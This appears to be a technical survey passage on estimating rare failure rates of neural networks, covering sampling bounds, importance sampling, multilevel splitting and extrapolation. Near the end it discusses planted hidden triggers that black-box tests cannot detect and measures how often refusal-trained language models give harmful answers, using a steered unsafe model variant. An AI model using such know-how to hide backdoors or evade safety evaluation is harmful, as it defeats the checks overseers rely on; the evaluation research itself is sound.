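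RF-ProVe has its own coverage theorem, which requires far more training data than the experiments used. The theorem requires more than n samples, on average, in every cube with sides of 2⁻ᴰ, where D is the depth of the trees. The experiments used D = 5, which gives 32ᵈ cubes for d inputs. CartPole, with four inputs, would need over 1.4 billion training samples, and LunarLander, with eight, would need about 1.5 quadrillion. Even on a more lenient reading, which requires n samples only in every leaf produced by five halvings, the total is more than 44,000. The reported coverage is therefore an empirical result, measured on 10,000 test samples.

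### CountingProVe: following one region at random

CountingProVe, from the counting paper by Marzari and colleagues, bounds the overall violation rate by examining just one small region per run. Each run goes as follows:

1. Draw a large uniform sample from the current box and find the violations in it.
2. Cut the box at the median of those violations along one input, so that each side contains about half of them.
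3. Toss a fair coin to decide which side to keep, and discard the other.
4. After s cuts, count the violations in the remaining box exactly.

If every cut divided the violations evenly, the last box would contain a fraction 2⁻ˢ of them, and multiplying by 2ˢ would recover the total. The program multiplies by slightly less, to leave a safety margin:

X = 2^(s−β) · (violating volume in the last box) / (volume of the original box).

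It repeats the run t times and reports the smallest X as a lower bound on p.

The proof works even if the cuts are badly placed. Any particular violating input survives one coin toss with probability ½ and all s tosses with probability 2⁻ˢ, wherever the cuts are. On average, then, the last box contains exactly a fraction 2⁻ˢ of the violating volume, so the mean of X is 2^(−β)·p. Markov's inequality, the starting point for the Chernoff bound, gives

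P(X ≥ p) ≤ 2^(−β)p / p = 2^(−β).

The smallest X exceeds p only if X exceeds p in all t runs, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). Marzari and colleagues chose β = 0.02 and t = 350, so the error probability is at most 2⁻⁷, or about 0.78%. Running the same procedure on the non-violating inputs gives a lower bound on the safe share, and subtracting that from 1 gives an upper bound on p.

The stated confidence is 99% both for each end of the interval and for the whole interval. Either end can be wrong, so the union bound guarantees only 98.4% for both together. Raising t from 350 to 383 would restore the 99%.

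On 34 ACAS Xu networks with property φ2, the intervals were 2.83 percentage points wide on average, and each took about four hours to compute. The interval is 0.45% to 5.01% for network 2_1 and 2.35% to 5.22% for network 2_7. Network 4_9 has results from several methods, including an exact count and a run of ε-ProVe that Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) report in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. The times come from different computers.

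| Method | Result for p on network 4_9 | Stated confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million samples, Clopper–Pearson | 0.14% to 0.16% | 99% | 0.5 s |
| ε-ProVe | at most 0.73% | 99.9% | 20 s |
| CountingProVe | 0.10% to 2.61% | 99% | 247 min |
| Exact count | 0.15% | certain | 12 h 21 min |

Plain sampling gives by far the narrowest interval short of an exact count, and it is also the fastest.

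### What CountingProVe reports when violations are rare

CountingProVe's lower bound shrinks faster than p and reaches 0 while violations still exist, because the program finds violations by uniform sampling. On the ACAS Xu networks, it samples 3 million points for each cut. If a sample contains v violations, their median typically misses an even split by a relative error of about 1/√v. For network 4_9, v is about 4,500 and the error is 1.5% per cut. Over 45 cuts the errors compound to about 10%, and the lowest of 350 runs will usually be about 30% below the average. If violations stay about as dense in the smaller boxes, this predicts a lower bound of 0.11%, close to the reported 0.10%.

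For a violation rate of one in 100,000, each draw contains only about 30 violations, and the same rough calculation gives a lower bound of a few per cent of p. At rates below about one in 3 million, most draws contain no violations, so the program has nothing to guide where it cuts. A small violating region will then usually lie entirely on one side of the cut, and the coin toss discards it half the time. If even one of the 350 runs ends in a box with no violations, the reported minimum is 0.

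The upper bound on p can be too high even when the network has no violations. If every cut divides the box into equal halves, the last box for such a network is entirely safe and fills 2⁻ˢ of the original, so every run estimates the safe share as 2^(s−β) · 2⁻ˢ = 2^(−β). For β = 0.02 this is 98.6%, which makes the upper bound 1.4%. Further runs can't lower it, because the 1.4% comes entirely from the safety margin β.

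In practice the cuts are slightly uneven and the bound is higher. Marzari and colleagues ran the program on five networks that fully satisfy another ACAS Xu property, φ3, and obtained upper bounds between 2.26% and 2.88%. The calculation used for network 4_9 predicts about 2.5% for these networks. By comparison, a million samples with no violations, which take about half a second, give an upper bound of 0.0005% at 99% confidence.

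A smaller β would narrow the margin, but keeping the same confidence requires the number of runs to grow in proportion to 1/β. Even if every cut were perfect, an upper bound of 0.01% on a safe network would take about 48,500 runs, or roughly three weeks at the reported speed.

Two of the φ2 intervals illustrate both weaknesses. The exact method in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) found that network 3_2 violates φ2 and network 3_3 satisfies it. CountingProVe's interval is 0% to 2.50% for 3_2 and 0% to 2.54% for 3_3.

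## Why rare failures escape a valid guarantee

Plain sampling also fails to distinguish a safe network from a slightly unsafe one, but only at lower violation rates than CountingProVe does. At violation rate p, n independent tests all pass with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so a sample contains at least one violation with probability 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, which the table lists.

| Violation rate p | 100 tests | 3,500 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
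|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻³ | 9.5% | 97% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.0% | 30% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.10% | 3.4% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01% | 0.35% | 63% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.001% | 0.035% | 9.5% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001% | 0.0035% | 1.0% |

The middle column is the sample that ε-ProVe draws in each box. If the violation rate is one in a million, about 0.35% of such samples contain a violation. The chance of detection falls fairly abruptly as the rate drops. At a rate of 3/n, 95% of samples of size n contain a violation, but at one-sixtieth of that rate only 5% do.

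### A true bound and a false reading of it

After 3,500 tests with no failures, the upper bound at 99.9% confidence is p ≤ 0.2%. This is the lowest upper limit that 3,500 tests can produce at that confidence. It is about 2,000 times the real rate of a network with p = 10⁻⁶, so for such a network the bound is true whatever the tests find.

The error is to read "at most 0.2%" as "none". The 99.9% confidence applies only to the first claim. A tester who concluded from every clean sample that a network had no violations would be wrong in 99.65% of tests on networks with p = 10⁻⁶.

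If a controller makes ten decisions per second and encounters violating inputs at the same rate as the test, a rate of 0.2%, which the bound allows, would mean a violation every 50 seconds on average. A rate of one in a million would mean one every 28 hours.

### How volume vanishes as inputs are added

Under uniform sampling, a violation rate can be tiny simply because the network has many inputs. A region that spans a tenth of the range in each of d inputs fills 10⁻ᵈ of the input box. For the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, that is one part in 100,000. For the navigation networks, which have 22, it is 10⁻²², and at the sampling speed reported for those networks it would take about 190 million years on average before a sample landed in the region.

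Such a region covers a tenth of every sensor's range, so it isn't narrow in any single direction. But a cube-shaped region would have to span 81% of each range to fill even 1% of a 22-input box.

The share of the input box that a failure fills depends mainly on how many inputs must fall within a limited range at the same time. The indoor robot's rule about short central readings involved three of its 11 lasers, so the dangerous situation filled 0.03% of the box whatever the other eight readings were. A failure that needed each of the 11 readings to lie within a particular tenth of its range would fill 10⁻¹¹ of the box. Uniform sampling is therefore good at finding failures that need only a few conditions, but very bad at finding those that need many at once.

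Networks with many inputs can still have high violation rates. Two of the three navigation networks violated their property on about a third or more of the box. Many small regions can add up, and Marzari and colleagues note in their survey that the failures of learned controllers often come from structured regions rather than isolated states. The outputs of a ReLU network change continuously with its inputs, so an input that clearly breaks a rule has a small neighbourhood of inputs that break it too. A counterexample from a verifier therefore normally implies that p is above 0 under uniform sampling, but p could still be 10⁻²² or less.

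Ordinary software has the same problem when few inputs can trigger a fault. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a safety monitor whose fault can occur only if the input is at least 50, which happens in about one run in 176. Out of 3,500 random runs, about 20 would reach the part of the program where the fault can occur, and the other 3,480 would give no information about how often that part fails. Even if none of the 20 failed, the failure rate within that part could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

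### Two networks that the samples cannot separate

Without further assumptions, a cleverer statistical method can't get more information from the same samples. Let network A satisfy the property everywhere, and let network B be identical to A except on a set S of probability p, where B always violates it. The test is black-box, meaning that the tester observes inputs and outputs but not the weights.

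With probability (1−p)ⁿ, all n inputs fall outside S. The two networks then produce exactly the same data, and any method must treat them alike. So, for every method,

P(it certifies B) ≥ P(it certifies A) − [1 − (1−p)ⁿ].

For p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 3,500, the chance of sampling at least one violation is 0.35%. A method that certifies a flawless network as free of violations 95% of the time will therefore also certify a network with this violation rate at least 94.65% of the time. This applies to Chernoff bounds, betting methods and Bayesian methods. A prior can make the tester more suspicious of both networks, but the tester still can't tell from clean data which one is being tested.

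The consequences are worse if S is rare in testing and common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. Let S have probability p under the test distribution and q in use, so that the true violation rates in use are 0 for network A and q for network B. If the sample misses S, the tester gives the same estimate for both networks, and the two errors add up to at least q. The expected error, averaged over the two networks, is therefore at least

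(q/2) · (1−p)ⁿ.

Srivastava's theorem has q/4 instead of q/2 because its proof first reduces the estimate to a yes/no decision, which halves the bound. Using q/2, with p = 0.01%, 1,000 tests and q = 100%, the error is at least 45 percentage points. If q equals p, the same formula gives less than 0.005 percentage points. The tester still can't tell the networks apart, but mistaking one for the other makes almost no difference to the estimated rate.

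Using earlier answers to choose each new input doesn't help in the worst case either. Srivastava uses a random hash function to scatter S over the input space, so each new input belongs to S with probability p regardless of the earlier answers. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of n queries falls in S is then at most np, which is again 0.35% in the example.

A set of this kind is like a list of secret passwords. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce one, but someone could create one by deliberately planting a hidden trigger. Real violations tend to cluster, and a network's safety margin often shrinks as the input approaches them. The methods in the next two sections exploit such structure or use the network's weights directly.

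*A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) concludes that testing a functional requirement depends on assumptions that black-box tests cannot verify. That theory does not readily extend to probabilistic requirements, but the two networks show the same difficulty with assumptions about structure. A limit on how fast the output can change would help a tester rule out small violating regions, but network B might exceed that limit only inside S, where the tester never tests.

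### Clean trials and a verifier's counterexamples

It is easy to find trained controllers that pass every random trial but can still violate a safety property. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 controllers for Particle World, a simulated arena in which an agent with four distance sensors moves towards a target. The five best reached the target in 91% to 97% of attempts, and none collided in 100 random trials. A verifier still found inputs for all five networks that made the agent break the rule that it must never step towards an obstacle by more than the distance to it.

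The two results don't conflict. By the rule of three, 100 trials without a collision support an upper limit of about 3% on the collision rate per trial, at 95% confidence. That limit holds only if the trials played no part in choosing the controllers. If all 250 controllers had a collision rate of 3%, about 12 would get through 100 trials without a collision, and a developer who picked those 12 would have controllers no safer than the rest.

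Later in the same paper, the five controllers had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% when run without a shield. The paper doesn't specify whether these rates are per trial or per step. If they are per trial, the worst controller had a 54% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, and the chance that all five would do so was 16%.

The verifier searched every combination of sensor distances, agent position and target position, including combinations that no arena could produce, so a counterexample alone doesn't prove that the agent can collide.

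*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by starting the simulation near the inputs that a verifier had found. The paper tested controllers trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and TD3, on a grid task called Jumping World and a robot navigation task with 17 inputs. The table gives the range across controllers.

| Task | Collision rate, ordinary starts | Violating share of the input box | Collision rate, starts near violations |
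|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping World (PPO) | 0% | 0.05–0.09% | 1.1–2.1% |
| Navigation (PPO) | 1–2% | 0.8–2.8% | 17–23% |
| Navigation (TD3) | 1–2% | 1.0–6.5% | 12–34% |

The Jumping World row is based on 500 episodes per controller, or about 120,000 actions, without a collision. The researchers take this as evidence that random testing misses what a verifier finds. They are right, but 120,000 independent uniform draws from the box would have been enough, since a violating share of 0.05% would have produced about 60 violations. The controllers must therefore have visited the violating regions far less often than uniform sampling would. Running more episodes of the same kind would have been a slow way to find violations, whereas a uniform sample of 10,000 inputs would probably have found several within a second.

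Testers can't rely on a list of dangerous states from one network to test another. When the navigation controllers started near a different network's violations, they collided in only 1% to 3% of runs, about as often as from ordinary starts. In Jumping World, the violating regions also moved between snapshots of the same network taken 20 training episodes apart. Retraining a network on its known failures may therefore create new ones elsewhere.

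### Inputs that a search finds and noise does not

The contrast is sharper in image recognition. An adversarial input is one that somebody has found by searching for a failure, usually by slightly changing an ordinary input. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained networks to distinguish pairs of categories in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, each represented by 3,072 numbers. The networks classified about 96% of the test images correctly. A search that followed the network's gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, found a small change that altered the label for about 90% of them.

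The researchers then applied 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable image. When these were up to twice as large as the successful attack, at least one changed the label for only 0.17% of the images. This share rose to 2.6% for changes up to five times as large as the attack, and to 41% for changes up to ten times as large. For a standard network on ImageNet, whose images have about 150,000 numbers each, the search found a successful attack for 94% of images. Random changes up to ten times as large as the attack changed the label for 2.5% of those images.

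The explanation lies in the number of directions. Random noise of length r spreads over d directions, so its push in the one direction that matters is typically about r/√d. With 3,072 inputs, √d is about 55, and noise ten times as long as the attack typically covers only 18% of the distance to the nearest label change. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the boundary between labels is flat and lies at distance a, a random change drawn from a ball of radius r crosses it with probability at most

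½ · (1 − a²/r²)^(d/2).

For r = 2a and d = 3,072, this probability is about 10⁻¹⁹². For r = 10a it is about 10⁻⁷, so 2,000 attempts should succeed on roughly 0.02% of images, but in the experiment they succeeded on 41%. Either the real boundaries curve towards the images or the search did not find the nearest violation. The formula explains why random noise is poor at detecting violations, but it greatly underestimates how often noise finds them.

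Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial inputs and errors under random noise are two signs of the same weakness. A flat error boundary shows why this is plausible. Suppose that independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each of an input's 3,072 components, and that the network errs on 1% of the noisy copies. The nearest violation is then 2.33σ from the original input, about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy, which is 55σ away.

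So random tests carry information about adversarial inputs, provided the noise is strong enough to cause some errors. This is consistent with the strong correlation Baluta and colleagues found between PROVERO's certified sizes and the size of the smallest successful attack. A sample with no errors is much less informative, because it gives only a lower limit on the distance to the boundary, and that limit depends on the boundary's assumed shape.

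### Whether tiny violating regions matter

Researchers disagree about whether a violating region that random inputs almost never hit should count against a network. Marzari and colleagues motivate PT-LiRPA by objecting that exact verifiers fail a whole region over one adversarial input, such as a change to a single pixel, whether the violations are isolated or fill much of the region. *PROVEN* (2018) had similarly argued that worst-case analysis may be too conservative when the distribution of the changes is known. Accepting a 99.99% guarantee let the method certify significantly larger changes.

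Requiring a network to withstand the worst case can also reduce its performance. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) attributes much of the performance that networks lose when trained against worst-case input changes to a few rare events. It proposes training networks to withstand most changes instead of all. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this approach beat every baseline by six percentage points on CIFAR-10 at resisting 99% of the changes within a given size. But a 99% standard tolerates a violation rate of 1%, which is 10,000 times one in a million. These results show the benefit of relaxing the worst-case requirement but give little guidance on what violation rate to accept.

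One form of the worst-case demand is impossible to meet. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) criticise the usual definition of global robustness, under which no small change to any input may alter the label. A classifier that uses more than one label must have a boundary where the label changes, and inputs next to that boundary will always fail. They also criticise sampling because it can offer probabilistic guarantees but not absolute ones.

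Tiny violating regions matter because a violation rate gives a harmless breach and a fatal one equal weight. Even a low rate can also produce many violations when a network makes many decisions. A thousand robots that each make ten decisions per second for eight hours a day make 288 million decisions daily. If the violation rate in use were one in a million, they would commit about 288 violations a day, though not every violation leads to a collision.

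An attacker searches for failures instead of drawing inputs at random, so a small volume of failing inputs offers little protection. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the images would have seemed safe under 2,000 random changes of up to twice the attack's size, but a search could find changes that made the network fail on about nine in ten.

Both sides can be right, because they have different uses in mind. Suppose a warehouse robot's operator has logged its real inputs, nobody gains by deceiving the robot, and a bumper stops it after a bad step. The expected harm is roughly the number of decisions times p times the average harm per violation, with p measured on the logged inputs. If that product is negligible, rejecting the network over one counterexample would be a mistake. In a network that screens files for malware, a violating region of the same size could justify rejecting the network, since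 attackers will search for it and can exploit it repeatedly. The defender needs to know whether violations exist and how hard they are to find, which p does not measure.

Aircraft systems may have no attacker, but they are used on many flights and their failures are very serious. Ray and Thakkar imagine a terrain warning that sounds too late for one particular combination of altitude, descent rate and distance to the ground. Finding that combination proves that the fault exists. To judge how much the fault matters, the certification authority also has to know how often the fleet meets that combination, and a volume computed over a box of possible inputs doesn't measure that frequency.

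## Sampling methods aimed at rare failures

Plain sampling needs about 100/p tests to estimate a violation rate p to within about 10%, and when p is small, the network handles nearly all of the tested inputs correctly. Rare-event methods use most tests on inputs where a violation is likely, then correct the estimate for this uneven sampling.

### Importance sampling

Let π(x) be the density of the sampling distribution and q(x) the density of a second distribution, the proposal, which the tester chooses. The tester draws n inputs from the proposal, gives each one the weight w(x) = π(x)/q(x), and averages the weights of the violations:

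p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · v(xᵢ), where v(x) is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

If the proposal produces an input 1,000 times as often as the sampling distribution does, a violation there counts as a thousandth of one. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples is p, because the proposal's density cancels:

∫ q(x) · (π(x)/q(x)) · v(x) dx = ∫ π(x) · v(x) dx = p.

This holds for any proposal that can produce every violating input. The choice of proposal affects only the variance, which is

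(p·w̄ − p²)/n,

where w̄ is the average weight of a violation under the original sampling distribution. In plain sampling every weight is 1, and the formula reduces to p(1−p)/n. If every violation had weight p, the variance would be 0 and one draw would give the exact answer. That ideal proposal is the sampling distribution restricted to the violations, so constructing it requires knowing where they are and how likely they are.

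Even a rough approximation can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose a network's only input is a sensor error with a standard normal distribution, and the network violates its property whenever the error exceeds 5. Then p is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. If the proposal is the same distribution shifted to centre on 5, half of the draws are violations. The weight of a draw x is e^(12.5−5x), which is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at x = 5 and decreases as x grows. Importance sampling needs 568 draws for a standard error of 10% of p, compared with 349 million for plain sampling.

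### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

In the example the tester knew where to centre the proposal. Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris described in 1951 for problems of particle transmission, works its way towards the violations instead. It needs a score s(x) that measures how close an input is to violating the property, with s(x) ≥ 0 for a violation. The tester sets levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0 and writes the violation rate as a product:

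p = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Six factors of 10% make one in a million, and a modest sample is enough to estimate a probability of 10%.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted the method to neural networks. Their program works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the sampling distribution and compute their scores.
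2. Set the next level so that the top 10% of the inputs reach it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. This spreads the copies over the region above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0, and multiply the fractions that survived.

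Step 4 takes most of the computation, at 10 million runs of the network per level. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million takes five rounds of this step, or 50 million runs, compared with the 100 million that plain sampling needs for 10% accuracy. For a rate of 10⁻¹⁰, splitting takes about 90 million runs and plain sampling takes a trillion.

Webb and colleagues tested the program on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. An exact method had shown that exactly 172 of them have violations. Splitting found violations for all 172, typically in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest. The two methods' estimates agreed closely where plain sampling was reliable. They also agreed on an image classifier with about two million weights. Splitting took 5 to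 15 minutes on that classifier, while plain sampling took an hour to test five million inputs.

Such estimates let a developer track changes in robustness that a yes/no check would miss. In another experiment, Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier as it was trained to withstand perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its resistance to perturbations of 0.2 also improved, but its resistance to those of 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds of training.

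If a property has no violations, the level never reaches 0, so the program stops and reports zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum (e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, in the digit experiment). Unlike the zero-failure bound, this estimate has no confidence level, because splitting finds a violation only if the score leads towards it. For example, the score may have a broad hill that peaks just below 0 and, elsewhere, a narrow spike that rises above 0. If no early sample lies on the spike, every later copy comes from the hill, and the run ends with an estimate of zero.

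### Learning where failures are likely

Many tests give no usable score for how close a safe run came to failure. A test may record only whether a simulated car hit the wall, for example. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this by training a second network to predict failures. A well-trained controller fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in the same controller's training, when it failed often. The method assumes that the finished controller fails in situations similar to those in which it failed earlier.

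The predictor f(x) estimates the probability of failure from a starting condition x, such as the shape of the track. To find a failure, the program draws many starting conditions, runs the controller on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until a run fails. To estimate the failure rate, it uses importance sampling with a proposal proportional to π(x)·√f(x). The proposal uses the square root because the same starting condition can lead to a failure in one run and not in the next. If f were exactly right, this proposal would give the estimate the smallest possible variance.

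The tests used a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that has to stay upright. The table gives the number of runs each task took. The figures for the search are medians over five controllers. "Estimate the rate" means getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability.

| Task | Plain sampling | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
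| Driving: estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor helps much more with finding a failure than with estimating the failure rate. A search can stop at the first failure of any kind, but estimating the rate accurately requires the proposal distribution to sample every kind of failure reasonably often.

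The predictor also helped choose between controllers. Of 50 versions of the humanoid controller, 36 never failed in plain tests, even after more runs than training had taken, so those tests could not rank them. Importance sampling picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one plain testing would have selected on average.

### When the proposal misses a failure region

Suppose the network in the sensor example also violates its property when the error is below −4. This second region has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, about 110 times that of the first. A tester who doesn't know about it still centres the proposal on 5. A draw from this proposal has about a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of falling below −4, so in practice none of the 568 draws will land there. The tester reports a rate of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ with an apparent standard error of 10%, but the true rate is more than 100 times as high.

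The estimator is still unbiased because, about once in 10¹⁹ draws, an input from the second region appears with a weight above 10¹⁴, which keeps the long-run average correct. These rare draws also make the true variance very large, but the variance the tester computes from the sample is small because the sample contains none of them.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result. They consider violations above γ and below −kγ, for any k between 0 and 3, and a proposal centred on γ. As γ grows, the number of draws needed for a correct estimate grows exponentially. With fewer draws, the estimate settles near the probability of the upper region alone, and the observed error does not show that the lower region is missing.

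They also demonstrated the problem with two standard methods on a two-input example with two failure regions. The cross-entropy method adjusts a proposal step by step towards the violations it has found. With a single bell-shaped proposal, it found only one region, and its estimates were about 50% too low, although their apparent error was mostly under 5%. Estimates from multilevel splitting were 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with a two-peaked proposal, but choosing one requires knowing, or guessing, that there are two regions.

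Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method will often underestimate the failure rate if the predictor overlooks some failures. They argue that the predictor missed none in their tests, because otherwise the variance would have been very large. The observed variance is weak evidence of this, as the sensor example shows. Their comparison with plain sampling, which used 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes, is much better evidence. However, a tester who can run that comparison doesn't need importance sampling, so anyone who does need it has to assume that the finished controller fails like its earlier versions.

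### Conditions that restore a guarantee

A simple safeguard is to draw a fraction α of the inputs from the original sampling distribution and the rest from the proposal. No weight can then exceed 1/α, so the variance is at most 1/α times that of plain sampling. This limits the damage from a bad proposal but doesn't find the missed region. With α = 10%, only about 57 of the 568 draws in the sensor example would be plain, and all of them would miss the region below −4 with probability 99.8%. A valid upper limit must allow for a region that only the plain draws can reach, so at 95% confidence it can't be much lower than 3/(αn).

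A tester who can read the network's weights can get a much tighter guarantee. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, assume normally distributed inputs and a ReLU network. They find the most probable violating input, which they call a dominating point. With the inputs scaled to be independent with equal variance, they draw a flat boundary through this point, perpendicular to the line from the mean, and count the far side as covered. They then search for the most probable violation not yet covered, and repeat until none remains. The proposal distribution is an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point.

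Bai and colleagues prove that the relative variance of this estimator grows at most like a power of the violation threshold, while p itself shrinks exponentially. Their proof also yields a limit on the weights that is useful at a fixed sample size. If there are r dominating points and the nearest is d standard deviations from the mean, no violation can have a weight above

W = r · e^(−d²/2).

Hoeffding's bound then applies to the weighted results, so with confidence 1−δ the true rate exceeds the estimate by at most W·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). In the sensor example with both regions, r is 2, d is 4 and W is 0.00067. With 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, the margin is 8.2 × 10⁻⁶, about a quarter of the true rate. Plain sampling with 10,000 draws would probably find no violation, which would give an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

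The hard part is finding all the dominating points. Each search is an optimisation problem with an on/off variable for every ReLU. The last search must prove that no uncovered violation exists, which is the kind of problem a verifier solves, and the guarantee is lost if the process stops before then. A network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 20 nodes, trained to classify telescope images, had 217 dominating points around one test image.

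For systems whose inner workings are unknown, Arief and colleagues assume that the failure region is orthogonally monotone, meaning that making a violating input more extreme in any coordinate always gives another violation. One safe test then shows that all inputs no more extreme in any coordinate are also safe. They train a classifier to recognise violations and adjust it until the region it marks as violating includes every input not yet shown to be safe. This region contains every violation, and because the classifier is a ReLU network, the program can find all the region's dominating points. Importance sampling then estimates the region's probability, which is an upper bound on p.

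They applied the method to a simulated car that follows another for 60 seconds while the car in front changes its acceleration at random every four seconds. Plain sampling produced no crash in 10,000 runs. Their method needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, and they estimate that plain sampling would have taken 3.7 months. Multilevel splitting and the cross-entropy method with a single-peaked proposal both gave stable estimates, but these were lower than those from two more flexible methods, which suggests that the first two methods missed some crashes.

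The guarantee doesn't strictly cover this test, because Arief and colleagues describe the driving task as only close to orthogonally monotone. Black-box tests can't confirm orthogonal monotonicity, just as they can't confirm other structural assumptions.

### Rare answers from language models

More recent work applies these methods to language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because each token is chosen at random, a model can answer the same question safely 9,999 times and harmfully the next time. For a fixed question, the sampling distribution is the model's distribution of answers, and p is the probability of a harmful answer.

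In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

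The proposal distribution was an unsafe version of the same model, made by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. Both versions assign a known probability to any given answer, so the weight is easy to compute. Estimates from 1,000 answers by the unsafe version generally matched those from 10,000 answers by the original model. Across the tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

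To limit the weights, they mix the unsafe and original models at every token and can switch to the original model after the first few tokens. This is weaker than the safeguard described above, because each token multiplies the limit on the weight by 1/α, where α is the original model's share of the mixture. If α = 10% at each of the first ten tokens, the largest possible weight is 10¹⁰, compared with 10 under the earlier safeguard.

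The comparison left out every request for which 10,000 plain answers contained no harmful one, so it provides little evidence about accuracy at rates far below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues nevertheless report some much smaller estimates, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. A tester can't tell from the estimate alone whether the true rate is that low or whether the unsafe version words its harmful answers in ways the original almost never would, and so misses the ones the original does give.

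Small changes in wording had a large effect on the estimate. When another model rephrased that request in 25 ways, the highest estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times the estimate for the original wording. Plain sampling confirmed that the riskiest rephrasings produced harmful answers at roughly the predicted rates. A precise rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will encounter.

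Angell and colleagues also describe a parallel method by Dorman and colleagues (2026). It uses a random walk, without a separate proposal model, to sample answers that a judge scores highly. Dorman and colleagues tested it on the readability of children's stories, not on safety failures.

### Extrapolating from the tail of a score

All of these methods must find at least one violation to estimate a rate above zero. Extrapolation avoids this by fitting a curve to the highest scores in an ordinary sample and extending it to the threshold. Marzari and colleagues use the same extreme value statistics to correct sampled ranges in PT-LiRPA.

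The estimated violation rate depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the scores. Suppose the scores have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a violation is a score above 0. A normal curve gives a violation rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. A logistic curve with the same mean and standard deviation looks similar near the middle but gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 400 times as high. Both curves will often fit a hundred sampled scores acceptably.

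In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared extrapolation with importance sampling on three small language models. The task was to estimate how often a model would give a particular token the highest score as the next one, given random strings of text from each of eight distributions. They chose tokens whose true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

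"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two forms of extrapolation. The simpler one assumes that the gap between the target token's score and the highest score is normally distributed. The other splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, enough to include events that the real sample missed. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and the estimate is wrong if they are dependent in the tail.

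Both importance-sampling methods did better than either extrapolation method. The recombination method came third, and the normal curve was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. These results probably overstate how well all the methods work, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, and a tester facing a truly rare failure has no true probabilities to calibrate against.

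Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation where searching for the rare inputs is hopeless. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. Treating the output as random gives the right probability immediately. The same assumption would fail for a network with a secretly planted trigger, because it rules out the kind of dependence that the trigger creates.

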